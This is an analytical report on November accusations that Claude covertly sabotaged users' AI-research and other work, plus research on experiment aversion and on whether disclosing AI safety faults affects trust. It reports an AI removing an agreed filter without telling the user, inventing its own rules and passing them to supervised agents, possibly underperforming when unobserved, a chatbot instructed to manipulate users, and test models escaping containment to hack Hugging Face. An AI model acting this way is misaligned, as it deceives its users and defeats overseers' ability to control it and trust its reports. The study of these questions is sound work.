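Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, had a different complaint. He accused Claude of secretly adding rules that ignored users' skin-tone preferences and of deliberately spoiling a model that estimated people's IQ, and he published time-stamped logs in support. As Pearl describes the logs, Claude seemed to agree to add the racial filter, then removed it without reporting it. Ifeng (凤凰网), in *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), adds that Kozloski accused Claude of inventing its own moral rules and passing them off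 through other agents it supervised.

Many people disliked the product, which one described as "a race and iq based dating app", more than the alleged sabotage. But even a customer with an objectionable project needs to know whether the software does what he thinks it does. If the logs are accurate, Claude could have refused openly but didn't. That would be a serious fault, though it has no obvious connection to a safeguard against building frontier language models.

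Other complaints were mixed up with old ones. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of the games company Epic, called Claude's behaviour "terrible" and said it had interrupted his research in set theory. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he later said he meant Anthropic's measures against distillation. People also shared screenshots of the June system card, including an excerpt about invisible interventions that Faisal called unverified. The excerpt was genuine but more than five months out of date.

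### Anthropic's denial, and what a confession is worth

Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He said the company had degraded the answers it gave customers about AI research only during Fable 5's first two days, and called that a mistake.

But Anthropic had made its latest model, Fable 5.2, worse at some AI research in another way. Arbus said the company had limited certain skills in training, leaving the model about as good at them as the older Opus 5.5. These skills included writing kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips, and, according to Huxiu, improving the design of large language models. Anthropic had announced these limits when it launched the model.

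Unlike the June safeguard, this limit is the same for everyone, and no classifier picks out particular requests. Customers who read the announcement would know which tasks to give to another model, but those who missed it would get weaker answers without notice, as in June. If Claude's kernel code is disappointing, the cause could be a limit that Anthropic deliberately trained into the model, rather than sabotage of that customer's project.

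Arbus offered a second explanation, which he called "overcaution". During long tasks, Claude sometimes sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself. He said this also happened outside machine learning, in models without the new training limits and in Anthropic's own work. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove its rules. Overcaution fits Kozloski's description fairly well and could explain an ignored instruction in Astropulse's code. It doesn't readily explain an inefficient training loop, which looks more like an ordinary bug.

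Drew Breunig, the founder of the software company Cmpnd, questioned a different part of the evidence. Several accusers had asked Claude whether it had sabotaged them and treated its apology as a confession. Breunig argued that interrogating a model proves nothing. According to Huxiu's summary of his argument, developers train today's models to be proactive and very compliant, so a model questioned angrily after a long and disappointing session will almost always apologise, even if it had made a good choice. Schirano himself reported that Claude would admit "it was a mistake", which is not an admission of sabotage.

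Breunig's argument rules out the confessions as evidence but does not explain the faulty code. According to Ifeng, he also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of frontier AI researchers.

Claude may also just give up too soon. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites Anthropic's own system card, which shows that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A customer who found her experiment abandoned might well suspect that Claude had done it deliberately.

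In an experiment, Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, told Claude Code that its code would train a new model and that no human would review it. Claude at first appeared to be slacking, taking 42% longer and writing 25% fewer kernels that beat PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning. Another researcher pointed out that Du had overlooked a time limit of 1,200 seconds. In a larger version with 36 tasks, the gap in quality shrank to 7%, which could be due to chance. Claude also wrote about a quarter more code and ran more commands when told that nobody would check, which does not suggest less effort.

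Anthropic's staff shared the corrected result, but it does little to clear the company. The difference could be due to chance, but it may also be real and too small to detect with 36 tasks. Du was also testing whether one message changed Claude's behaviour. If Anthropic weakened all of Claude's work on kernels, both halves of the experiment would suffer equally, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

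### Did June lead to November?

The hidden safeguard may only partly explain the November accusations. The June card gave people something to quote, and Anthropic's past conduct made the charge easier to believe. Huxiu predicted that users would raise the same suspicion at every new sign of trouble because their trust had already been damaged.

But the order of events does not show that one caused the other. Developers had accused Anthropic of quietly degrading Claude Code before Fable 5 existed. In 2025, months before Anthropic's hidden safeguard, ChatGPT users accused OpenAI of secretly switching their models. The new training limits in Fable 5.2 may have caused real disappointments, and a post with nearly 3 million views would bring out similar stories even if Claude were no worse than before. Kozloski's complaint might have appeared anyway, because it was about a dating app. To measure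 the effect of the events in June, researchers would need to compare what people who know about the hidden safeguard and people who don't believe about the same faulty code.

### What would settle the matter

The accusers mostly lacked a fair comparison. Astropulse compared one project by Claude with one by Gemini Neon, though the quality of a model's code can vary from day to day. He also knew which model had produced which pictures. He used a competing product as his auditor, and a model asked to look for damage will usually find some. People whose projects went well had little reason to post, so most of the posts came from people with bad experiences.

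A better test would start with several hundred programming tasks and two descriptions of each. One description would present the code as part of a new language model, and the other as part of something harmless that needs the same calculations, such as a weather forecast. Researchers would run each version several times in fresh sessions, on Claude and on competing models. They would score the results by hidden tests and running speed. Where a person had to judge, as with Astropulse's pictures, that person would not know which model or description lay behind the work. The researchers would publish their tasks, prompts and scoring rules in advance, so that others could repeat the test. The likely explanations predict different results:

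| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | Claude does about equally well under both descriptions |
| Skills limited in training | Claude is unusually weak at kernels under both descriptions, but not at other programming |
| Rules that Claude made for itself | Failures cluster in long sessions, and clearing the rules reduces them |
| Interference with AI research | Claude does worse when the code is for a language model, and its competitors do not |

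The test would have to be fairly large. If interference reduced Claude's success rate from 80% to 70%, researchers would need about 300 independent attempts under each description for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Du's 36 tasks were far too few for that.

Even a large test could miss interference that depends on the customer. In June, Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated mainly in fewer than one in a thousand organisations, so a researcher with a new account might never encounter something similar. Some test runs would therefore have to use the accusers' own accounts and start from the same files and instructions they had used when the work went wrong.

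A gap in performance also wouldn't show who was responsible. Claude might have become reluctant to help build other models even if nobody at Anthropic wanted that. To distinguish this from a deliberate policy, an outside examiner would need the company's training records and the settings it uses to run the model. Arbus invited Schirano to call him, which may have helped with that one complaint, but other customers can't check anything from a private call.

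## Do people object to experiments as such, or to what is done in them?

People who learned that a company had tested something on them often complained of being treated like lab rats. They may have resented being in an experiment at all, or resented what it did to them, such as replacing the model they had paid for. If people dislike experiments as such, a company that wants to test safeguards will lose some goodwill even when the test is harmless and openly announced, but if they dislike only bad treatment, it can test freely as long as users would accept every version being tested.

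Psychologists call an objection to experiments as such "experiment aversion", meaning that people judge an experiment to be worse than the policies it compares. They have argued since 2019 about whether it exists. Most of their evidence comes from short invented stories about hospitals, employers and shops.

### Badges, posters and Dr Jones

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 online workers read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters. In one version, the director has a safety checklist printed on the back of every doctor's ID badge. In another, the checklist is on a poster in every treatment room. In the other versions, the director runs an experiment that randomly assigns patients to a doctor with the badge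 or a room with the poster.

Each person read one version and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badge and 4.35 for the poster, but 2.74 for the experiment.

None of the versions mentioned consent, and a patient in the badge hospital had no more say than a patient whom the experiment assigned to a badge. Yet in four studies in which researchers sorted participants' written explanations, 18% of the people who rated experiments complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who rated policies. The researchers also found that 24% of those who rated experiments objected to experimenting on people, with phrases such as "guinea pigs" and "playing with lives". Only one of the 791 people who rated a policy wrote anything similar, although an untested policy also puts lives at risk.

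Nearly one in ten participants thought that the doctor or some other expert already knew what worked, or should have known. Someone who runs a test admits to not knowing, and people may trust them less for it. A company that switches on a safeguard for everybody sounds more confident, even if it knows no more about what works.

Readers might also have preferred one policy and objected to anyone getting the other, so the researchers described a Dr Jones who prescribes one of two approved blood pressure drugs, called only A and B. People still rated the experiment lower. In another version, patients saw whichever doctor was free, and some doctors always prescribed A while others always prescribed B, so chance decided the treatment even without an experiment. The gap in ratings shrank by about 30%. When the researchers repeated that version on a different survey platform, the gap was much smaller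 and could have been due to chance.

The pattern did not depend on education or knowledge of science, and healthcare workers showed it as strongly as the public. It was weaker outside medicine. In a scenario about autonomous vehicle design, 28% objected to the experiment, while 11.5% and 19% objected to the two policies. There was no clear difference in a scenario about basic income.

Meyer and colleagues also cite a real case, in which the education company Pearson randomly gave schools versions of its software with or without encouraging messages, and the press condemned the test. Nobody seems to have minded the older software, which had no messages. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so if Pearson had added the messages for everyone, it would probably have made its product worse and drawn no protest.

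### The worst thing in the basket

In the same year, Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*, that people judge an experiment by its least acceptable condition. In six studies, people judged either a company's change of policy or an experiment to test it. They accepted experiments in which every policy was acceptable on its own, even when the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. They objected to experiments that included an unacceptable policy, though less strongly than to the policy itself.

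In an interview for Do Better's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn said that people don't object to experiments as such, but do object to experiments that include things they dislike. He gave the example of an employer who wants staff to exercise. People accept a payment of €5 for going to the gym, so they also accept an experiment that pays some employees and not others. They don't accept a fine for staying away, so they reject an experiment with fines.

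He also suggested why a test might seem less bad than the policy alone. A lecturer who gave students mild electric shocks for no reason would seem sadistic, while one who did it in a controlled study might at least learn something.

The OkCupid case fits fairly well with the view that people object to what is done in an experiment, rather than to experiments as such. The site showed a few people false compatibility scores as a test, and hardly anyone would have thought it better to show them to all its customers permanently. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo also found that fewer people disapproved of an experiment on Facebook's feed when it only added happy posts.

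The two teams may have disagreed partly because they asked about different things. For a related study, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2018) planned to describe two ways for Amazon to recommend products, based on customers' ratings or on Amazon's profit. They would then ask regular customers, "Is it okay for Amazon to do this?", on a scale from 1 ("really bad") to 7 ("really good"). A shopping recommendation matters much less than an infection, and people may call something okay for a shop that they would not call appropriate for a hospital.

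### How averages can mislead

The teams also disagreed about how to compare ratings. Suppose ten users rate two personalities for a chatbot from 1 to 5. Five give the warm personality a 5 and the brisk one a 1, and the other five do the reverse, so each personality averages 3. All ten then give a 2 to an experiment that would assign people a personality at random. The experiment's average is lower than either personality's, but each user rated it above the personality they liked less. They may dislike only the risk of being assigned that personality, not experiments in general.

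Each of Meyer and colleagues' participants rated a single option, so their averages could not rule out that people objected to the experiment because they objected to one of the treatments in it. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) illustrate this with desserts in *Experimentation Aversion*. If 30% of people can't digest dairy and another 30% are allergic to peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30%, but a random choice between the two is objectionable to 60%.

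Some of the original figures closely fit this pattern. In a story about retirement plans, each of the two policies drew objections from 19.4% of people, and the experiment drew objections from 36.8%. If nobody objected to both policies, 38.8% objected to at least one. In all seven stories set outside hospitals and clinics, the same sum matches or exceeds the share who objected to the experiment, give or take a fraction of a percentage point. But the sum is only an upper limit on the share who objected to at least one policy, since some people surely objected to both.

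To get a better estimate, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new people to rate both policies in those seven stories. They measured how closely each person's two ratings agreed and used this to pair the original answers as if one person had given both. The lower rating in each pair averaged 3.44, and the experiments averaged 3.48, so the aversion disappeared. Meyer's team did not accept that this had corrected an error, and said the critics had combined old and new data to generate a different conclusion.

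The reanalysis left out the hospital checklist and Dr Jones scenarios, which the critics faulted for other reasons. Only people who read about the checklist experiment could see that the director had two ways to save lives and was giving each patient just one, for no stated reason. Dr Jones seemed unsure how to treat his patients only in the version where he ran an experiment, and a medical trial without oversight might be illegal.

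The critics' comparison of an experiment with each person's lower-rated policy is also biased. Suppose a woman thinks two policies are equally good, but is equally likely to rate each one 3 or 4. Her ratings of each policy would average 3.5, but the lower of the two ratings would average 3.25, because she would give both policies a 4 only a quarter of the time. If she liked an experiment slightly less and rated it 3.3 on average, it would seem no worse than her lower-rated policy. The comparison therefore tends to miss mild aversion to experiments, which makes any aversion it does find more convincing.

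### Showing everyone all three options

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), including Meyer, answered the critics in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. They showed each participant both policies and the experiment on one page, so they could compare each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of the policy they rated lower. They used five stories with 1,955 people in total. The critics preferred three of the stories, which were about genetic testing, retirement plans and autonomous vehicles.

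| Story | Each person's lower policy rating, on average | Experiment, on average | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five stories, people on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. About a quarter of all participants called the experiment inappropriate but neither policy inappropriate, which averaging can't explain. The critics' complaints about the hospital and Dr Jones also don't apply to the stories about genetic testing and retirement plans.

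However, showing people an experiment and the two policies on one page may create some of the dislike being measured. In the 2019 study, people who saw only the genetic testing experiment rated it 3.60, while those who saw it beside the two policies rated it 3.17. The hospital checklist experiment was rated higher beside the policies (3.33) than alone (2.74). Heck and colleagues accept that the information people have affects how they judge a test. They suggest that organisations could win support for tests by describing untested policies as "a shot in the dark based on the highest-paid person's opinion".

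People also disagreed about the drug experiment. A clear majority ranked it as Dr Jones's best option, but its average rating was lower than that of either drug because a large minority strongly disliked it. If chatbot users are similar, a company could face angry criticism on social media over a test that most of its customers support.

The story about autonomous vehicles is the closest to an AI product, and the only one where people rated the experiment above the policy they liked less. Heck and colleagues could not explain the exception. Perhaps people think it obvious that the makers of self-driving cars still have a lot to learn. Even there, 16% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. There seems to be no comparable study of chatbots, so any claim about ChatGPT or Claude users is extrapolated from hospitals, pensions and cars.

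### Later studies

Meyer and colleagues had warned that officials who expect objections might drop their trials or run them in secret. Panagiotis Mitkidis agreed in Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* that "if general experiment aversion really existed, we'd have a problem". In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023), Mažar, Christian Elbæk and Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies and got the same result. They then ran six modified versions and concluded that the aversion was neither general nor robust.

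Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the modified versions had changed too much at once. Participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor, answered six questions instead of one, and read about past events instead of present ones. Nobody could tell which change mattered, and answers to some of the six questions still showed aversion. Participants may also have stopped paying attention to the long descriptions. Bas and colleagues are right that this is weak evidence against experiment aversion. But if such changes can make the aversion appear or disappear, it is hard to predict how users will react to a test of a chatbot.

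A larger study used the critics' strict comparison, which sets the experiment against both policies, from the start. For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians between August 2020 and February 2021. Depending on the scenario and the group, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both policies, and 6% to 35% rated it above both.

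People disliked experiments on mask rules and on how to position patients on ventilators, but showed no clear aversion to trials of new Covid drugs and vaccines. Vogt and colleagues saw reasons to expect either reaction to the drug and vaccine trials. These trials might be more acceptable because no sensible person thought the right drugs for a new disease were already obvious, but the urgency might make people less willing to risk giving anyone the worse treatment. The lack of known drugs does not explain why people also showed no clear aversion to a trial of ways to reopen schools. Vogt and colleagues also report that, in separate work, many people objected to such experiments even when they were told that the researchers in the story would obtain consent. A company that asks its users first can therefore still expect some complaints.

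### Running a test and being in one

Disapproval of experiments in surveys does not always carry over into decisions. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) used a real German programme that gives poor households vouchers to replace old refrigerators. The organisers could send every household a letter about what it would lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside every household's refrigerator, or randomly assign each household to the letter or the reminder and compare the results.

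When the choice was hypothetical, 39% of participants picked the experiment as the most morally appropriate option. When the researchers asked another group what they would do themselves, 61% chose it. The researchers then told 500 people that their choice might determine what happened to 200 real households, and 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 welfare officials and other practitioners.

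The 39% figure reflects less hostility than it seems to, because participants had to pick one of three options and only 8% picked the reminder. The rise to 72% suggests that many people with moral doubts about a test will still run it to learn something.

However, these people were choosing for others. They would not receive the letters, and they might later earn money by predicting the results. That puts them in OpenAI's position rather than its users'. The study helps explain how decent people in a company can approve a test that customers later resent, but it can't show that the customers would have agreed to it.

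The people who build AI also differ from the public about consent. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public on whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the practitioners, 64% were against this and 31% in favour, compared with 90% against and 4% in favour among the public.

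The question concerned data rather than experiments, and a novelist whose book is used for training has a different grievance from a user whose chatbot changes overnight. The respondents were also volunteers, whom the researchers recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, Reddit and a site where people swap surveys. With 76 practitioners, chance alone could move the 31% by about ten percentage points either way, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. If practitioners are similarly relaxed about consent to experiments, product teams can't rely on their own sense of what users will accept.

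### A hidden safeguard, a routing test and a moved button

Neither view implies that people will accept a hidden safeguard like the one in Claude Fable 5. The views differ on how researchers would have reacted if Anthropic had weakened the answers to only half of the flagged requests, to measure the effect. If people judge an experiment by its worst condition, researchers would have been no angrier than they were, and perhaps a little less angry. If people dislike experiments as such, researchers would also have objected to the comparison itself.

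Anthropic applied the safeguard to all the flagged requests, without a comparison group, and researchers were still furious. The safeguard itself was therefore enough to anger them. This doesn't refute experiment aversion, which is an objection to testing policies that people otherwise accept.

The case also fits poorly with *Critical Condition*. Participants in those six studies tolerated deception as long as the policies themselves were acceptable, whereas Nathan Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to restrict its model openly and objected mainly to the secrecy. Secrecy could be counted as part of the policy in Fable 5, but if everything people dislike counts as part of the policy, no result could show that they object to experiments as such.

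OpenAI's routing of emotional conversations is less clear evidence. On the worst-condition view, people who had chosen GPT-4o would have been at least as angry if OpenAI had announced the switching as permanent, and people who didn't care which model answered would not have minded the test. Experiment aversion predicts that calling it a test made matters worse, and that even some indifferent users would object. Most of the complaints were about flatter answers, lost choice and missing notice, which favours the worst-condition view. But the router apparently switched models based on what people wrote rather than at random, so users were not reacting to an A/B test in the usual sense.

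The two views differ most on harmless changes. Suppose OpenAI moves the button for a new chat from the left of the screen to the right for half of its users, and measures how quickly they find it. If people object only to bad treatment, nobody should mind, even if they know about the test. If people object to experiments as such, some of those who would accept the button in either place will still object to the test. They would probably be far fewer than the quarter whom Heck and colleagues found, because their scenarios were about health, money and cars. People accepted the experiments in *Critical Condition*, which Heck and colleagues describe as low-stakes.

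In his interview with Do Better, Simonsohn advised companies not to be afraid of telling users about their tests. He said that companies unsure whether a policy was acceptable could survey users first. Surveys are a good way to check a change to a button, but they work less well for a chatbot's behaviour, since surveyed users would probably have approved the flattering version of GPT-4o.

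## Does disclosing a safety problem raise or lower trust in the developer?

Simonsohn's advice to tell users about tests is harder to follow when a developer has found a fault in its own model. After Anthropic published its tests of Claude Opus 4, a journalist at Fortune (2025) heard acquaintances call the results "scary" and "crazy". Their alarm doesn't show whether disclosure lowered trust in Anthropic or preserved some of it, because nobody knows how the same people would have reacted if the company had kept quiet and an employee had leaked the results a year later.

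An experiment could test this by having several thousand people read about an invented AI developer. They would be randomly assigned to read that the company had announced that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in a safety test, that a newspaper had uncovered this result, or nothing about the result. Everyone would then rate the company's competence, intentions and honesty separately, because an announcement could easily lower the competence rating and raise the honesty rating.

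No published experiment seems to have tested whether disclosing a safety problem raises or lowers trust in an AI developer. Several studies come close, but each lacks a developer, bad news, or a comparison between disclosing a problem and getting caught.

### Openness without bad news

The most closely related study is about openness in general. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) had 600 people in Singapore grade fictional AI companies. Each description listed only five facts: how much the company explained about its technology, whether it considered society and its customers, whose standards it followed, what data it used, and how well its product coped with complex situations. Each fact had a good, a middling and a bad version. Each participant graded 40 companies, and the researchers excluded the first 13 as practice.

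The researchers estimated that a company described unfavorably on every factor would get a grade of about 2.9. Fully explaining how its AI worked added 1.8 points, and explaining it selectively added 0.9. Foreseeing the benefits to society and taking customers' feedback into account added 1.5. By the same estimates, having a product that could handle many complex situations, rather than only standard ones, added 0.14, about one-thirteenth as much as full explanations.

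Real customers are unlikely to weigh things that way. Someone who grades forty lists in a row will probably look for whatever sounds virtuous, and "provides full explanations" does. Prissé and colleagues themselves suggest that people cared little about performance because they assumed the product would do what they needed. The explanations also did the fictional companies no harm, because no list included an unpleasant fact revealed by a company's openness. The result therefore supports only the claim that people like open companies when the openness reveals nothing bad.

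Full explanations raised the grade more when the company also listened to its customers. OpenAI might therefore have gained less from explaining its routing system than these averages suggest, because users could not change or decline it.

### Owning up and getting caught

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, compared disclosing AI use with being caught using it, though they didn't study AI developers. In 13 experiments, participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI in their work, including professors, analysts and investment funds, than in those that didn't disclose it.

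*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosing AI use lowered trust in research with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor dropped by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Softer wording, such as adding that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the loss. People with favourable attitudes to technology also lost trust, but less.

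Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. Schilke called exposure "the worst possible outcome" for trust. An article from the University of Arizona, where both researchers work, concludes that being upfront may be the better policy.

The advice to disclose overlooks people who kept quiet and were never found out, who were trusted most of all. A professor who is sure nobody will find out loses trust by confessing. The experiments therefore support disclosure only for people who face a real risk of being found out.

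It is hard to say how much of this applies to an AI company that reports a fault. Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by legitimacy, meaning that people see work done with AI as less proper. A safety team that finds a fault is doing what people expect of it, so an AI company might lose less trust than the professor did. But a fault in a model can also hurt the person reading about it, which could make the loss larger. The percentages are therefore a poor guide. The finding that admission loses less trust than exposure is more likely to hold, because when a problem is exposed, people can object to the concealment as well as the problem.

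The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), 40 people read news articles with no note about AI use, a one-line note or a detailed one. Only the detailed note lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe, though both notes made them check sources more often. With 40 readers, the study could have missed a small drop from the one-line note. If the finding holds for safety reports, a 300-page system card could harm a company more than a single vague sentence. That would be a bad reason to disclose less, since readers who check more carefully after a warning are using it as they should.

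### Warnings about a manipulative chatbot

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested what happens when people learn that a chatbot is manipulating them. Each of 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to push people towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. About half the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase and an explanation of how it might be influencing them.

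The warnings protected people well, limiting the chatbot's effect on their beliefs to 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points in the unwarned group. The warnings also lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions, from an average rating of 5.02 to 3.51.

A gap of 1.51 points could be large or small, depending on how much people's ratings ordinarily differ. An effect size accounts for this by dividing the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual ratings typically lie from the average. The standard deviation here was about 1.8, and 1.51 ÷ 1.8 is 0.84. Researchers call this measure Cohen's d and would write the result as d = -0.84, with a minus sign because the warned group's ratings were lower.

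By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.84 means that a randomly chosen warned person would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen unwarned person about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The largest difference in Facebook's mood experiment was 0.02 standard deviations, which would correspond to 50.6%.

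The participants who lost trust in the chatbot were right to do so, because it was trying to mislead them. Their ratings of its ethics fell by 0.85 standard deviations and their ratings of its ability by 0.52, so they seem to have judged it more dishonest than incompetent. However, the warnings came from a separate interface that the researchers had built, so they resembled exposure by an outsider more than an admission by the chatbot's developer. Participants did not rate the developer.

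Trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups. Smith and colleagues took the final measurement after telling everyone about the manipulation, so this result can't rule out that warnings do extra damage to AI's reputation. Even with everyone informed, the belief that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had seen the warnings, by about 0.32 standard deviations.

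People who had seen the warnings also still rated the chatbot's advice lower than the others did, even after everyone knew the truth. Learning the bad news early did not soften its effect in this case, but the warned group had spent the rest of the conversation watching the chatbot try to manipulate them.

People lose trust in other AI systems after one fails, according to *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025). Bad news may also weaken confidence in safety testing. In a side experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI, including a passage that compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were less confident that anyone could test AI for safety.

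This evidence is weak because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after people read the articles, and the articles were not a company's own reports. But it suggests that a company that publishes an alarming test result, hoping to show that its tests work, may instead convince readers that the technology can't be adequately tested.

### Saying nothing about safeguards

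A developer can also disclose that it lacks protection against some danger. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in a May 2024 survey of American adults. They asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had feelings. Some read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some read that it had none, and some read nothing about safeguards.

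People rated their support for the project from -2 to 2. Average support was 0.25 with safeguards and -0.70 without them, a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations. Opposition was 30% with safeguards and 60% without them.

Average support was 0.04 among people who read nothing about safeguards, and 34% of them were opposed. They were almost as supportive as people who read that there were good safeguards. Among the AI researchers in the same survey, support averaged 0.54 when they read that there were safeguards, 0.52 when they read nothing about them, and -0.60 when they read that there were none. People may assume that a company has taken precautions, or they may not think about it until someone raises the subject. In either case, a company gains little support by announcing good safeguards but loses a lot by admitting it has none.

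These safeguards would protect the AI from suffering, though, and customers might care much more about safeguards that protect them. Participants also rated a project, not their trust in the people who run it. A poll about data centres found a similar gap. In the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 57% of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 opposed a local data centre that came with no AI-specific rules. Opposition fell to 38% when the data centre came with safety rules. But the poll had no version that left rules unmentioned, so it can't show whether saying nothing about them would have kept opposition low here too.

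The four main experiments differ from the missing one as follows:

| Study | Concerns an AI company | Bad news | Compares admission with exposure | What people rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prissé and colleagues | Yes, invented | None | No | The company |
| Schilke and Reimann | No | Use of AI at work | Yes | Trust in the person or organisation |
| Smith and colleagues | No | Manipulation by a chatbot | No | The chatbot, its advice and AI in general |
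| Dreksler and colleagues | Yes, imagined | Missing safeguards | No | Support for a project |

Schilke and Reimann's work deserves the most weight for a company deciding whether to disclose a problem, because it is the only one of the four that measures the effects of both disclosing and staying silent. However, its subject is the furthest from AI safety.

### Companies that told, and one that didn't

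Specialists in crisis communication call it "stealing thunder" when an organization reveals its own bad news before anyone else can. The evidence on whether this works for AI companies comes mainly from individual cases and share prices.

The robotaxi company Cruise is the standard example of the danger of staying silent about a safety problem. Cruise did not volunteer that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the company failed to make sure that regulators noticed the dragging and left overly favourable news reports uncorrected. Its fear of bad headlines ended up doing it more harm, including a loss of trust.

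Cruise shows how badly concealment can end, but a collection of such cases can't show how often it does, because successful cover-ups stay hidden. The paper's lesson that "the cover-up is always worse" is therefore too strong.

Share prices provide broader but less direct evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that type of risk. Early warnings may reduce the total loss, but investors might also have marked the shares down when they read the warning, in which case the company only took part of its loss sooner. Many of these warnings are also generic. A sentence in an annual report about the possibility of inaccurate chatbot answers is very different from an admission that a particular chatbot failed.

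OpenAI made a much more specific admission in July 2026. While it was testing the hacking skills of several models in a closed environment, the models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which held data related to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then contacted the company and took responsibility, and it went public on 21 July, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

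Many people were unimpressed. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, objected to the story of a model "going rogue", which shifted the blame from the people who ran the experiment to the software. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought the episode made both companies look a little too good.

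Their suspicion points to a difficulty peculiar to AI. A carmaker gains nothing by announcing that its brakes fail, but an AI company that announces a dangerous model is also advertising a powerful one, so readers can mistake a true disclosure for a boast. Hutchins thought the important facts were the weak containment and poor monitoring, which make the company look bad. A company that wants to be believed would probably do better to lead with those.

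The case is also only a partial test of stealing thunder. Hugging Face had already revealed the break-in and had good reason to look for the culprit, so OpenAI may have had little chance of avoiding being identified.

### When silence costs more

Suppose a company has found a fault and cares only about keeping people's trust. If it discloses the fault, it loses *d* points of trust for certain (*d* here is not Cohen's d). If it stays silent, it loses nothing unless someone exposes the fault. Exposure has probability *p* and would lose the company *e* points in total, for both the fault and the concealment.

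The average cost of silence is then *p* × *e*. Disclosure costs less when *d* is smaller than that, which is the same as:

*p* > *d* ÷ *e*

Suppose disclosing a problem lowers trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and having it exposed after staying silent lowers trust by 25. Silence and disclosure then lower trust equally, on average, when the chance of exposure is 40% (10 ÷ 25). If the chance is 20%, silence lowers trust by an average of 5 points and looks better than disclosure. If it is 60%, the average loss from silence is 15 points, so the company should disclose the problem.

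The chance of exposure at which disclosure becomes the better choice depends on how much people resent the concealment itself. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 10 points. If exposure lowers it by 12, the company keeps more trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 83%. If exposure lowers it by 50, disclosure is better once that chance is above 20%. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that exposure lowers trust more than disclosure does, but nobody seems to have measured either effect for an AI developer, so these numbers are invented.

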